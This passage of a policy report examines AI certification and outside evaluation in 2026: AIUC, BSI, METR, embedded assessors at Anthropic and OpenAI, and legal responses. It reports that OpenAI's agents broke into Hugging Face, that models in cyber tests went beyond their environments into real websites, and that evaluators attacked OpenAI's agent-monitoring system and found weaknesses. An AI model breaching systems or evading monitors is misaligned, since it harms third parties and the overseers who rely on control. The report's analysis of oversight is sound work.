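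AIUC therefore helps write the standard, decides who has met it and can earn money by insuring those who pass. Having to pay claims could make it stricter, but it could also become more lenient if a certificate helps to sell a policy. Suppose, using invented figures, that passing a weak agent brings in $100,000 in fees and premiums and raises the chance of a $1 million claim by 5 percentage points. Expected claims rise by $50,000, so AIUC still makes money by passing the agent, and it would lose money only if the added risk exceeded 10 percentage points. Its actual incentive would depend on its prices, its policy limits and how much of each claim it has to pay itself.

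Security executives who buy AI agents have good reason to want tests that protect their own companies, but less reason to insist on tests for harm to outsiders. No government has a say in which tests are used. ANAB has accredited Schellman to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, but that gives ANAB no control over the certificates AIUC issues under a different standard.

### BSI's three schemes

On 14 October 2026 BSI launched three product assessments. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each covers.

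| Scheme | What BSI examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk biometric systems | Technical documents, quality management and, where relevant, the model and its data | For now, preparation for the assessment the EU's AI Act requires |
| Applications built on large language models | Whether a finished product, such as a chatbot, gives correct, relevant and non-toxic answers | A report on strengths and weaknesses |
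| Risk management for one product | How the developer identifies and controls that product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |

The second scheme comes closest to testing what an AI system does. BSI tests the customer's finished application, including its data and safeguards, so the result is more informative about that application than a test of the underlying model would be. However, correct answers and polite language have little to do with the catastrophic risks that governments fear from frontier models.

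BSI is not yet a notified body under the AI Act, so its biometric assessment cannot provide the approval that some companies will need from December 2027. A competitor, DEKRA, received Dutch accreditation for the same kinds of biometric system in March but had not announced its designation as a notified body either. If BSI is designated, the Act's ban on consulting will require it to ensure that its preparatory work with a company hasn't included advice on how to pass.

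BSI promoted the launch with a survey in which 67 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. The survey measures demand for reassurance, and a weak test could reassure customers as much as a strong one.

### Outside evaluators before 2026's incidents

For years developers decided which outside tests to commission and how to report the results. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with private groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and that it reported their findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant".

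METR, which began as part of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023, is one of the most active evaluators. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluation work, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its finances therefore let it risk displeasing a developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

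METR has used its independence to publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from AI that automates AI research and found that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the sample size and to the questions' wording and lack of detail, and cited its own earlier research showing that answers to such surveys tend to be poorly calibrated.

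This is better evidence of independence than any policy statement, since Anthropic had a clear interest in a favourable review. However, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reached the same verdict, applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR could also embarrass Anthropic but could not make it delay a model or withdraw its report.

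Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations can inform repeated rounds of tests and fixes before developers decide on a release. The developer thus has the final say even when the tester is independent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it is very difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings in which it was tested.

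Evaluators also need supervision, partly because they hold developers' secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and someone later systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR's own assessment is that nobody reached sensitive information.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk and Cotra from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

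OpenAI and the researchers planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The three researchers had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the admission comes from the researchers.

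OpenAI saw the report before publication and redacted parts of it. The researchers said they had noted every removal by OpenAI that was important to their conclusions. They had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's comments. They acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction choices reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

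That worry is equivalent to an auditor's fear of losing a client, even though METR doesn't depend on fees. The researchers were unusually open about it, and they stood by their findings. But apparently only OpenAI, the company under investigation, could both compare the draft with the full transcripts and ask for changes. Outsiders could criticise the published reasoning but had little way to find out what the researchers had missed. A public authority with its own access to the transcripts could have checked a sample of the work, as the re-checkers did in Gujarat.

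### Irregular's mistake

The contractor Irregular tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. On 29 July 2026 it told OpenAI that a test environment meant to be sealed off had been connected to the internet by mistake, and that a model had entered a real website. OpenAI (2026) published an account on 4 August, in which it also mentioned related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

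Irregular deserves credit for reporting its own error. It paused the tests and began an audit, and OpenAI reports that the affected parties were told. At the time of the announcement, Irregular had found no effect beyond the website's own data. But Irregular was investigating its own mistake, and the public account came from OpenAI, its client. Irregular was also preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely, and OpenAI planned to contribute.

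OpenAI praised Irregular and said it looked forward to continuing the partnership, though it could have punished the firm by ending the contract. Leniency may have been sensible, since harsh treatment could discourage the next tester from admitting a mistake. But the owner of the website had never agreed to the test and had no part in choosing the tester. A court might award the owner compensation, but the new American laws on AI auditors had not taken effect, so Irregular had no government approval under them that officials could suspend.

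Britain's AI Security Institute, a public evaluator, made a similar mistake that month. It deliberately gave models internet access during a cyber test without telling them clearly how they could use it. It later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July, contained it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

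Public ownership therefore did not prevent the error, but it does allow ministers and Parliament to demand an explanation, whereas Irregular is accountable mainly to the developers that hire it. A regulator could reduce this difference by requiring every tester to report such an incident within a fixed time and to stop similar tests until someone else had checked the repairs.

### Evaluators inside the companies

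In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", and his company endorsed editorial independence for assessors.

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, because they feared that trade secrets would reach competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

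Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees had moved into the company, with access close to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admitted the comparison was imperfect. Its main flaw is that bank examiners work for a public authority, and the bank cannot ask them to leave.

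Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, evaluators argued that nobody with other significant business with a developer should do this work. Accenture is too large to depend on an evaluation fee, but a harsh report could damage a partnership worth much more.

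OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for disputes, staff interviews and conflicts of interest. The table compares the terms for three of the teams at the two companies. The terms for Transluce come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and those for Apollo come partly from its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

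| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most internal tools, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
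| Limits on publishing | Redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance | Redactions; staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | Redactions; no results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can do about a limit | Say publicly that the redactions went too far | Explain publicly how it affected the conclusions | Appeal to executives and a board committee; report refusals publicly |

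Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears complaints about access and could put pressure on managers, but it is part of the organisation being assessed. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

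Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will instead share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks much like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he welcomes all four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Illinois will require an audit of roughly that kind from 2028.

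Former employees were harsher. OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face breach. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Korbak calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop quietly. Korbak may not be impartial, having been fired, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, also criticised the terms, noting that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees.

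OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The company could still prove its critics wrong, since Transluce's pilot had not begun when it published its terms. A smaller exercise has already produced results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and had found several new weaknesses.

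### Whether any of this has changed national rules

None of the certificates described here appears to have caused a country to change its law. A government loses little if a local company lacks an AIUC-1 certificate, whereas Thailand lost hosting rights and the use of its flag when WADA found it non-compliant. BSI, a private certifier, designed its biometric scheme to fit a law the EU had already written.

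Outside evaluators have reached lawmakers more directly. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face breach and similar risks across the industry. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has also spoken there about AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such evidence can help legislators write better rules, but legislators can ignore it.

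In November California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. California could bring the case without a certifier's permission or an adverse certificate. If the case goes ahead, the court may be able to order OpenAI to produce documents that it can withhold from its own assessors.
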